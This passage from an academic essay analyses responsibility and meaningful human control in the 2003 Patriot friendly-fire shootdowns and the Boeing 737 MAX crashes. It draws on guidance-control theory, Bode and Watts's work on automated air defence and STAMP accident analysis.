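The Patriot case closely resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of informed programmers and uninformed commanders. Hawley understood what automatic mode could do but had no authority over it. The commanders had that authority and accepted responsibility for their units, but they overestimated the system. Unless some senior officer was in a position to know what Hawley knew, nobody met the tracing condition. The Army had carried out the tests itself, which suggests that some senior officers were in that position.

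### The Air Force withdraws permission to fire

The Air Force managed the airspace, so it had operational control of Patriot units. After the loss of the F/A-18, Hawley writes, it barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically authorised it. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the war. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, and luckily no more missiles came that it needed to stop. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot engagements when Hawley wrote in 2017.

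The sequence is strikingly like the one at the FAA.

| | FAA and the 737 MAX | US military and the Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings before the first accident | Doubts of authorised representatives; approval went ahead | Near misses, test results and Hawley's paper; automatic mode stayed in use |
| After the first accident | Directive on the runaway-stabiliser procedure; fleet kept flying | Launchers on standby; batteries stayed in automatic mode |
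| After the second accident | Grounded the fleet | Withdrew the authority to fire |

In the middle row, both institutions chose a measure that would work only if the operators knew how the machine would behave, but neither made sure they did. The directive did not mention MCAS, and according to Hawley, the tactical director did not know or remember that readying a launcher would fire it.

Both institutions were reactive, since each eventually stopped using the system because of the deaths. The FAA had more control over its interim decision, because it had more than four months and a numerical forecast, whereas the Patriot's commanders had about ten days during an invasion. The commanders also had a stronger moral reason not to stop, because a Patriot that cannot fire leaves the people beneath it exposed, while a grounded airliner endangers nobody. Under the tracking condition, the Air Force's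 order made the Patriot respond better to the presence of friendly aircraft and much worse to the presence of enemy missiles.

### Whether permitting is enough

One objection is that an approver permits an action but does not produce it, just as a parent who lends a son the car does not drive it. Guidance control is supposed to depend on the process that actually leads to the outcome. If the objection succeeds, the FAA controlled the 737 MAX's certification and the Army controlled the Patriot manual, but neither controlled the crashes or the missile launches.

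Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of omissions partly answers it. In one of their examples, a man on a beach sees a child drowning and decides not to bother helping. Unknown to him, sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. He is to blame for not trying, but he is not responsible for failing to save the child, because he could not have succeeded. Control over an omission depends on whether acting would have changed the outcome.

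If the FAA had grounded the MAX in December 2018, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 would not have taken off with the original MCAS. The FAA's link to the earlier Lion Air crash is less clear, because a better-informed FAA would still have had to notice the flaw, insist on a change and get the right one. But Boeing had a record of changing the design when the FAA required it, so a demand that MCAS use a second angle-of-attack vane would probably have worked.

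Besides approving the systems, both institutions influenced how people operated them. The FAA agreed to take MCAS out of the manual and decided what to tell pilots in the directive. The Army drilled its crews to fire early and trust the computer, which helped cause the launch at the Tornado.

The objection is strongest against the people who wrote the rules of engagement. Their rule allowed a crew to defend itself and left the decision to it. Forbidding self-defence would have prevented the loss of the Tornado but could have led to other deaths, as the Air Force's later order might have done. The planners who routed the Tornado fall somewhere in between. They did not choose to fire, but they chose its route and could have found out where the batteries were.

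### Human control as a habit of institutions

The military's approval is hard to assess partly because it had a formal requirement for human control. Hawley writes that "positive human control" had been mandatory for about 20 years without anyone clearly defining it, and that it had little effect on how the Army developed or operated its air defences. In that situation, the term comes to mean whatever people do in practice. Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that this has happened with air defence around the world.

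Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and studied the human role in the Patriot shootdowns and the destruction of three airliners (Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020). They conclude that human control over such systems has become "meaningless" in two senses. Operators cannot really deliberate, because the systems are too fast and complex. And as designers hand over more tasks to the machine, the term "human control" means less and less.

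The second sense matters more for institutions. Bode and Watts define a norm as an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behaviour. At least 89 militaries use air-defence systems, and each time one of them fields a system whose operator does little more than watch, that role looks more normal. The norm can form without any government announcing or defending it. Diplomats at the United Nations have been debating since 2014 how much human control the law should require over future autonomous weapons, and Bode and Watts fear that existing practice will decide the question first.

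They propose that international law should require three things of the person who operates such a weapon:

- an understanding of how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses;
- enough understanding of the situation around it;
- the ability to scrutinise the machine's decisions instead of over-trusting it.

The 2003 crews fell short on all three of Bode and Watts's conditions for human control. According to Hawley, the tactical director did not understand how standby and automatic mode worked together. The battery that shot down the Tornado was cut off from the wider picture of the airspace, and Army training discouraged scrutiny. Only the Army could have supplied what was missing, through instruction, communications equipment and a different style of training. Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use more decisive than control during research and development,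 but their conditions suggest that whether operators have that control depends largely on what an institution did beforehand.

Bode and Watts's evidence comes from failures, which show how human control breaks down but not how often it works, as it did when Alpha Battery decided to hold fire in 2003. Speed also limits human control. Hawley shares most of their worries but thinks that a mass ballistic missile attack does require near-autonomous operation, because operators who intervened too much could be overwhelmed. Bode and Watts accept that training cannot solve the problem entirely, and it is unclear whether any operator could meet their conditions in the time available.

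If operator passivity is the norm, it makes the institution less receptive, because an army that regards a passive operator as normal will not see passivity as a reason to change anything. It also affects ownership, because having a person at the console makes it easy for everyone above them to believe that somebody else has taken responsibility.

### What changed in aviation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. It also gives the FAA a say in which of a manufacturer's employees may act on the agency's behalf, and allows the FAA to fine supervisors who interfere with them. In 2024 the FAA also required aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and reducing hazards.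 The international reviewers had suggested such systems to give safety specialists some independence from designers.

These measures mostly make it more likely that news of a change like the one in March 2016 reaches somebody who can act on it. None of them determines how quickly the FAA will ground an aircraft when it has a forecast like that of December 2018. For the MAX itself, the FAA also had an independent team of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing evaluate the new MCAS, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

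With another part of the Act, Congress itself weighed reasons as an approver. The Act set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could not approve an airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two more versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Both conditions address problems the two accident crews had faced.

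### Weapons policy and the later shootdowns

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. But the 2023 version exempts from this review operator-supervised systems that defend a manned site against sudden or massed attacks, which fairly describes the Patriot's main job. The exemption supports Bode and Watts's argument because it treats the existing arrangement as accepted and reserves extra scrutiny for departures from it.

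The question had become political by early 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the AI company Anthropic clashed over fully automated weapons. Days later, on 2 March, three American F-15Es supporting the war against Iran came under fire over Kuwait and crashed. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

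Evidence suggests that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter shot down all three F-15Es, although many people assumed that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) called the Patriot explanation the general consensus and linked the incident to the 2003 shootdowns. The Wall Street Journal attributed the shootdowns to the F/A-18, citing three people familiar with the initial findings. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* could not confirm that report but considered the damage to one aircraft consistent with it. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) reported that pilots interviewed on Iranian state television in June claimed their raid on an American base had caused the confusion in which a Kuwaiti jet fired. The pilots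 had an obvious interest in taking credit.

There is still no official account of the weapon, and Air Data News noted that neither Central Command nor Kuwait had publicly confirmed it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, a tally updated in September or later, lists the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire, based on Central Command's March statement. If a fighter pilot did fire, the case is poor evidence about the Patriot or automated weapons, though it would still raise questions about those who coordinated the two air forces.

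The US Navy has published much more about its own case. On 22 December 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F that was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, and narrowly missed another. Both crew members survived. The Navy identified three contributing factors, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*:

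- the cruiser had too few opportunities to train with the rest of the carrier's group;
- its crew lacked "forceful backup", the habit of speaking up firmly when a colleague may be making a mistake;
- the group as a whole lacked cohesion.

Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the full 152-page investigation found the shootdown entirely avoidable, and that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to it over a long period. These findings place much of the cause in decisions made before the ship reached the Red Sea. The British Board and Hawley had similar findings about the Patriot, and the Navy had more than 20 years to learn from those cases.

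On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after a wave of Iranian drones and missiles. The pilot ejected and was in good condition, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), and a full investigation was under way. Two days later the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The new term draws attention to whoever chose the target, whereas the Navy's investigation of the Gettysburg had traced the error to training and equipment.

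## Why the verdicts differ, and rules for choosing

Calling a shootdown "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire" moves attention from an institution to a person without adding any fact about the shootdown. Choosing a different mechanism can likewise change a verdict on control without adding any facts. The table gives a verdict for each of the four events under each of the four placements. Each cell lists, in order, whether the mechanism met Fischer and Ravizza's definition of responding to reasons, whether anyone owned it, and how much control this amounts to. All sixteen verdicts come from applying the theory to the evidence about the accidents, and none comes from a published author. The F/A-18 row follows Hawley's account, in which the tactical director did not mean to fire.

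| | Operator | Software | Design team | Approving institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Responsive if the launch was a judgement, not if it was a drill. Owned. Control only if it was a judgement. | Not responsive. No owner. No control. | Barely responsive. Probably no owner for the missile criteria. Little control. | Responsive. Owned in parts, but not as a combination. Partial control. |
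| F/A-18 | Responsive. Owned. Control of the order, not of the launch. | Not responsive. No owner. No control. | Barely responsive. Ownership unclear. Little control. | Responsive. Owned. Control of the decision to stay in automatic mode. |
| Lion Air 610 | Responsive. Owned. Control of the pilots' own actions, little control of the dive. | Not responsive. No owner. No control. | Responsive. Owned. Control of the design. | Responsive only if Boeing's authorised employees count as part of the FAA. Owned. Control uncertain. |
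| Ethiopian 302 | Responsive. Owned. Control early in the flight, none by the end. | Not responsive. No owner. No control. | Responsive. Owned. Control of the design. | Responsive. Owned. Control of the decision to keep the MAX flying. |

The software has no control in any row. In the other columns, someone usually controls something, but that may be an order, a design or a decision to leave an aircraft in service.

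The FAA's ownership is an inference from its job, since an agency that certifies aircraft knows that people will hold it answerable for them. Boeing had more control before the second crash than before the first, because by then it knew what MCAS could do. According to MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024), Boeing vice president Mike Sinnett at first promised a redesign in "maybe six weeks-ish", but Boeing had not finished it when the Ethiopian aircraft took off.

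### What drives the differences

The test holds the mechanism fixed while varying the reasons, so the result depends on which facts count as part of the mechanism. If the Patriot crew's training to trust the symbol is part of the mechanism, their launch at the Tornado was a drilled response; otherwise it was a judgement. Holding more details fixed leaves the mechanism fewer ways to respond.

Michael McKenna, a philosopher of free will, considered the extreme case of this, in which tiny physical details of the brain define a mechanism, so any variation makes it a different one. Taylor (2016), in *Remixed Responsibility*, replies that responding to reasons is a large-scale property, which such a detailed description would leave out. This reply rules out the finest descriptions, but it doesn't help us choose between "drill" and "judgement", because both are large-scale descriptions.

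Carl Ginet proposed dropping mechanisms and asking whether the agent, as he actually was at the time, would have responded to reasons. Fischer was open to the idea but suspected that the same puzzle would return, because one would have to specify which features belong to the agent as he actually was. The case of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado supports his suspicion, because at the time they had learned to trust the symbol but were also capable of doubting it.

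A variant of Fischer and Ravizza's drowning-child example raises the same difficulty. In the original, sharks in the water would have stopped any rescue. In the variant, the sharks are in a pen, and someone would release them if he saw the man on the beach jump in. Fischer and Ravizza hold the man responsible only in the variant, because they keep the actual conditions fixed and disregard anything that would have happened only if he had jumped. Ginet sees no difference between the two cases.

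The Ethiopian pilots faced something similar after they cut the power to the trim motor. MCAS could not move the stabiliser again unless they turned the power back on. If that makes MCAS a penned shark, we should disregard it, and the crew controlled whether the aircraft stayed out of trim, because electric trim would have corrected it. If the false sensor reading makes MCAS a shark already in the water, the crew did not control this, even though the facts of the flight are the same.

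The verdicts also depend on which reasons count. The table uses Fischer and Ravizza's definition, which a mechanism can meet even if it misses the reason that mattered. Todd and Tognazzini's stricter version requires the agent to be able to recognise the reason actually present. By that standard the Tornado crew did not have control, and probably neither did the tactical director or the Lion Air pilots. Boeing's team still did, because its employees had described the faults in writing, and so did the FAA in December 2018, because it had a written forecast of further crashes.

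Time has a similar effect. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. More than two years passed between Boeing's decision to strengthen MCAS and the first crash, and the Army had eleven years after Hawley wrote his paper. A mechanism that runs for years will probably meet good reasons to change course and respond to at least one. Some of the contrast between the operator and the institution may therefore reflect how long each mechanism ran rather than how well anyone thought.

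A mechanism that lasts for decades can also change while keeping its name. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which includes the MAX among its historical cases, argues that over decades of mostly successful collaboration, trust between Boeing and the FAA replaced independent checking. If so, the FAA's record with earlier 737s is weak evidence of how its 2017 process would have responded to a danger. The paper also cites the congressional finding that FAA managers overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns about certification. It does not connect those concerns with MCAS, but the finding shows that "the FAA" can cover two groups that responded differently to the same reason.

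### The last person to act

A simple rule would place the mechanism in the last person whose action affected the outcome. That person usually has the newest information and the last chance to prevent the harm, and the rule gives operators a reason to be careful. Many investigations stop at that person. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) repeats an explanation by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT: investigators who look for a chain of events struggle to find an event that led to the operator's decision, so the chain ends with the operator. Bergstra and Burgess note that Boeing blamed pilot error early on, and call this the default strategy for blame in most accidents.

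The rule works tolerably well for the Tornado, where the last human act was the crew's deliberate launch. In the F/A-18 case, the last human act was a change to the launchers' status, and if Hawley is right, nobody intended that as a decision to fire. The MAX crashes are worse for the rule, because the last thing the pilots did on both flights was try to raise the nose. A stronger motive for care would not have helped them, because they were already using all their strength.

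### Whatever the output could not do without

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish being in the loop from being on the loop by the person's causal role. They compare a person in the loop to a gate, because the process needs that person's contribution, and a person on the loop to a switch, because that person can only correct the process. A person whose sign-off is compulsory is in the loop, even if signing off has become routine.

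Baum and Laux use these definitions to classify people's roles and deliberately avoid committing to a theory of moral responsibility. Still, the definitions suggest a placement rule under which the mechanism is whatever the output could not have happened without. The rule is attractive because necessity is a matter of fact and does not depend on what anyone believed or who looks guilty.

However, Baum and Laux point out that the classification depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. They describe a car that changes lanes only if the driver confirms, chooses its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for her to intervene. She is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. She has a role in emergency braking only if she can adjust the settings beforehand.

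The verdict on the F/A-18 engagement also depends on where the process begins. If it begins with a launcher at ready in automatic mode, the Patriot fires by default and its operators are on the loop. If it begins with the launchers on standby, nothing fires without an order, so the tactical director is in the loop. Both descriptions cover the same few seconds, so anyone applying the rule must first decide where the process begins, which is most of what the rule was supposed to settle.

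Necessity is also too broad a test of control. Baum and Laux add that a person on the loop who intervenes becomes necessary for the particular result. Each time the Lion Air captain, and later the first officer, trimmed nose-up, he reset MCAS, which would otherwise have moved the stabiliser only once. The two pilots therefore became causally necessary for the later activations by resisting the earlier ones, though neither knew that MCAS existed. The workshop that rebuilt the sensor was also necessary for the crash.

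Baum and Laux exclude ordinary design decisions because their definitions cover systems in operation. They still count a person as on the loop if she sets limits in advance for a particular deployment of a working system and can revise them later. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles fit this description. According to McCarthy, the battalion's headquarters could have used a radio relay to tell the battery that shot down the Tornado to narrow the criteria, and the crew could have typed in the change. By Baum and Laux's definitions, the headquarters was on the loop before the Tornado appeared, although it had no part in the launch.

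### The easiest change

Another rule places the mechanism wherever a change would most readily have prevented the harm. This rule is useful because it identifies something people can fix, and lawyers use a version of it for defective products. Bergstra and Burgess report a test that W. Bradley Wendel, a law professor at Cornell, proposed for Boeing. The test requires an alternative design that would have prevented the accidents, that someone with ordinary professional knowledge could have suggested, and that works properly in all relevant circumstances. Wendel's candidate was an MCAS that acts only when both vanes agree, which is close to what Boeing later built.

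Whether that alternative works depends on what MCAS is for. Bergstra and Burgess observe that if MCAS protects against stalls, requiring both vanes to agree makes it more likely to stay inactive when it is needed. The worry is weaker if, as KNKT and EAIB describe, MCAS was meant to make the control column heavier. Bergstra and Burgess cite the computer scientist Peter Ladkin, who argues that nobody can criticise a component's engineering before knowing what it is supposed to do.

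The rule gives too many answers for the Tornado. Better wiring in the cockpit warning, a full set of IFF codes or a different approach route might each have saved the aircraft. The easiest remedy may have been a single radio call. An RAF unit with Rapier missiles regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, but it neither logged nor reported a fault in the Tornado's. McCarthy could not establish whether the unit had failed to query the aircraft, overlooked the missing reply or had a fault of its own, and the transponder may also have failed later. Even if the unit was careless, it did not control the launch of an American missile.

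Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a stricter and more precise definition. A person is responsible for an outcome if he could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. In their example, a driver brakes at a yellow light and a lorry hits him from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the collision, but the driver in front could have, by driving on. Only the driver in front is therefore responsible, although he was trying to obey the law.

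This definition gives equally odd results for Lion Air 610. By KNKT's account, the crew could have saved the aircraft by leaving the electric trim alone. Because the definition has no condition about what a person knew, they count as responsible for not doing something no sensible pilot would have tried. The definition also conflicts with Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control. Jiang and Naumov attribute to Frankfurt the principle that a person is responsible only if he could have done otherwise, but Frankfurt stated that principle in order to reject it, and Fischer and Ravizza built their theory on his rejection.

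### Whoever took responsibility

Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition suggests placing the mechanism with whoever took responsibility for it. This rule has the best claim to come from the theory itself, since Fischer holds that an agent acquires control partly by taking it. Institutions can also apply it in advance by saying who will answer for what. Congress did something like this in 2020 when it restricted which compliance findings and safety assessments the FAA may delegate, a change that *Analysis of the Organization Designation Authorization in Aircraft Certification* (2022) describes.

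Applying the rule after an accident punishes conscientious people. The authorised representative at Boeing who raised concerns about MCAS in June 2016 treated the danger as his business, while the colleagues who reassured him did not, so the rule makes him responsible for the mechanism and not them. The rule gives no answer for the Tornado shootdown if engineers and commanders each left the criteria to the other.

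People can also assign responsibility to somebody who never accepted it. Bergstra and Burgess analyse the MAX with promise theory, which describes a system by what each part promises to do. In this theory, no agent can promise anything on another's behalf, because it lacks the other's knowledge and abilities. By assuming that pilots would correct MCAS within seconds, Boeing in effect made a promise on behalf of pilots who had never heard of it.

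Baum and colleagues, writing about people who delegate work to AI agents, defend a kind of responsibility that a person can have without accepting it. Someone who sets the conditions in advance must answer for what follows even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. By the same reasoning, the Army would have to answer for using the Patriot's broad criteria in Kuwait, regardless of whose job its officers thought it was to change them. That seems right, but having a duty to answer for an outcome is weaker than having guidance control over it.

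### The whole system, or several mechanisms

One could avoid choosing by counting all the people, software, designers and institutions as a single mechanism. No part produced any of the accidents alone, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already allow a mechanism to extend across people and machines. The whole air-defence system in Iraq was also fairly responsive to the presence of friendly aircraft, since Patriots shot down only two of them.

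The difficulty with drawing the system's boundary this widely is that nobody took responsibility for the whole, and nobody was in a position to understand all of it. The boundary also includes the victims. The Tornado's transponder and its navigator's checks were part of the system that should have identified the aircraft, so the two airmen count as part of the system that killed them. Including the pilots of the two airliners in the same way groups the people who tried to stop the dives with the people who made them possible.

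The remaining option is to accept several mechanisms at once and give up on a single verdict. Taylor quotes Fischer and Ravizza as presupposing that "for each act, there is an intuitively natural mechanism". Each accident involved many acts. For example, writing the missile criteria, training the crew, routing the Tornado and launching the missile were different acts by different people, and the deaths were a consequence of each. The table's columns then no longer conflict, because they concern different acts.

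Fischer's discussion of the Joint Assassins case supports this. Sam shoots a mayor who would have died at that moment anyway because of a second assassin. Fischer holds Sam responsible for the death, while Ginet holds him responsible only for its happening as a result of his shot. Fischer concedes that he and Ginet may blame Sam equally in practice, and neither thinks the second assassin excuses Sam. The four accidents are closer to Jiang and Naumov's example of two factories, in which the fish in a river die only if both factories pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible.

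Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and regard it as a defect in a way of making decisions, because each party can blame the other. That happened after the Ethiopian crash, when the Ethiopian investigators concentrated on MCAS and the French and American ones wanted more attention to the pilots. But the blame-shifting assumed that finding one party in control clears the others. If several mechanisms coexist, finding one party in control does not clear the others. This rule holds up best of those considered here, but it does not determine how finely to describe each act, so the Patriot crew's launch against the Tornado can still be described as a drill or a judgement.

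### STAMP

Leveson's safety engineering method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), avoids the choice of mechanism. It treats safety as a matter of control rather than of reliable parts. In this model, an accident happens when nothing enforces the limits that keep a system safe, which can occur even if every part works as designed. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) lists the elements of a STAMP model: controllers, the processes they control, sensors that observe the processes and actuators that carry out commands. Analysts arrange them in levels, with each level setting limits on the one below and receiving feedback from it.

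Every controller also needs a model of the process it controls. A human controller's model is what they believe about the process. Accidents most often happen when the model is wrong. McCarthy applied CAST, the version of STAMP for investigating accidents, to the loss of the Tornado.

| Level | What went uncontrolled | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado crew | The aircraft did not identify itself, and the cockpit gave no warning | The IFF was working |
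| RAF air wing | Ground crew checked only Mode 4, and nobody checked replies in flight | Somebody would report a fault |
| Patriot battery | It had no Mode 1 codes and no data link | Mode 4 was enough to identify friendly aircraft |
| Battalion headquarters | It let the battery rely on one means of identification and did not narrow the missile criteria | Possibly that IFF would be enough |
| Land and air commands | Despite having liaison staff, they did not coordinate flights with the Patriots | None given |
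| Combined headquarters | Its policies on IFF checks, shared airspace and missile criteria were inadequate | Checks on the ground were enough |

McCarthy worked from the published British and American reports, so the beliefs in the last column are inferences about what people probably thought. The analysis still adds to the inquiries by assigning each failure to the level that could have prevented it, whereas the British Board listed eight contributory factors side by side. The table also shows that almost everyone was relying on the same IFF reply.

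Lopes Rose's 2024 MIT thesis, *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, applied CAST to both MAX crashes. Workshop slides on the same study (Rose, 2024) compare two assumptions behind Boeing's safety assessment. The documented assumption was that pilots would recognise continuous unintended nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser and follow the checklist for it. The undocumented assumption was that a false MCAS activation would always move the stabiliser continuously. Instead, MCAS moved it in separate bursts. The checklist began with the condition that the uncommanded movement "occurs continuously", so it did not match the Lion Air crew's problem.

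According to Lopes Rose, the industry's standards give little guidance on finding unnoticed assumptions or on accidents in which nothing breaks. They also handle circular causes poorly, such as a pilot's correction that sets off the next activation. In the test's terms, this suggests that Boeing's team was less receptive than its employees' warnings imply, because its methods were not designed to find this kind of danger. But one engineer asked in 2016 whether repeated activation was a safety issue, so the methods do not fully explain why Boeing left the repeated activation in place.

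STAMP mostly replaces the question of responsibility with one about control, meaning the use of feedback to enforce a limit. A thermostat does this without recognising reasons or accepting responsibility. Leveson regards blame as the enemy of safety, and McCarthy aimed to understand why people made their decisions without blaming them. But CAST also involves checking whether anyone was ever given responsibility for enforcing each limit. The findings are evidence about ownership, and if several mechanisms coexist, they offer a practical way to separate those mechanisms, one for each limit.

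The boundary problem remains because the analyst chooses the level of detail and where the structure ends. McCarthy's structure stops at the combined headquarters in Qatar and leaves out Raytheon and the Army's engineers and testers. The broad missile criteria therefore appear as something commanders failed to narrow, not something designers wrote. Lopes Rose mainly analyzes the methods of the people who designed and assessed the aircraft. Leveson supervised both theses. The accidents differed, but part of the contrast between the verdicts comes from where each analyst drew the structure's boundary.

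### Whether the choice is arbitrary

People may define the mechanism to fit the verdict they want. Someone who wants to blame the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado can call the launch a judgement, and someone who wants to excuse them can call it a drilled response. Fischer admits that there are "puzzles associated with mechanism-individuation", although he does not think them fatal.

Consistency limits this freedom. Anyone who treats the soldiers' training as part of their mechanism should treat schedule pressure as part of Boeing's, and then explain any difference in the verdicts. One difference is that Boeing's engineers had years to act, and several voiced doubts. Earlier statements about the system also matter. A Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the trained pilot was part of the system. If Boeing counted the pilot as part of its safety case before the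 second crash, it cannot treat him as an outsider afterwards, and gaps in his knowledge of MCAS were defects in Boeing's own mechanism.

Redescribing the mechanism also leaves many of the verdicts unchanged. The software fails the test for control under any description, and Boeing has control over the design whether the agent is the chief engineer, the team or the company. Only the verdicts on the Tornado crew and on the FAA before the first crash change easily. The theory is indeterminate about those two, but that does not make it arbitrary about the rest.

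Hindsight is a harder problem, because everyone now knows the vane mattered. On 13 March 2019, the day the FAA grounded the MAX, Benno Baksteen, a former president of the Dutch pilots' association, still said there was no problem with the aircraft and China had been too cautious in grounding it. Bergstra and Burgess, who report this, wrote later that year that it might be difficult to tell which steps in the MAX's development had been defective.

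One answer is to use only evidence that existed before each accident. The slow response in the simulator, the question about a single sensor, Hawley's paper and the FAA's forecast all qualify. But picking these warnings out of everything written at the time also relies on hindsight. Large engineering programmes produce many warnings, most of which may come to nothing, and the inquiries did not count the ones that did. This objection is weakest for the FAA's forecast, because the agency's own staff had already estimated how many crashes to expect.

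The last objection is that somebody is always in control if the boundary is drawn widely enough. Every operator had a trainer, every trainer worked for an institution, and some senior person there could have asked the right question. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose a limit. The responsibility assigned to a person should match that person's ability and authority to control the system. They offer this as a guide for designing AI systems, not for judging accidents. Applied here, it excludes the Safeguard engineers, who had no authority over the Patriot in 2003, and reduces Hawley's share, because he had the knowledge but could not change Army practice. It still includes Boeing's chief project engineer, because he had the authority to reject the redesign.

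Widening the boundary does not always succeed. In the Tornado case, a wider boundary includes the battalion, the airspace planners and the headquarters in Qatar, but none of them had accepted responsibility for the combination of faults that led to the shootdown.
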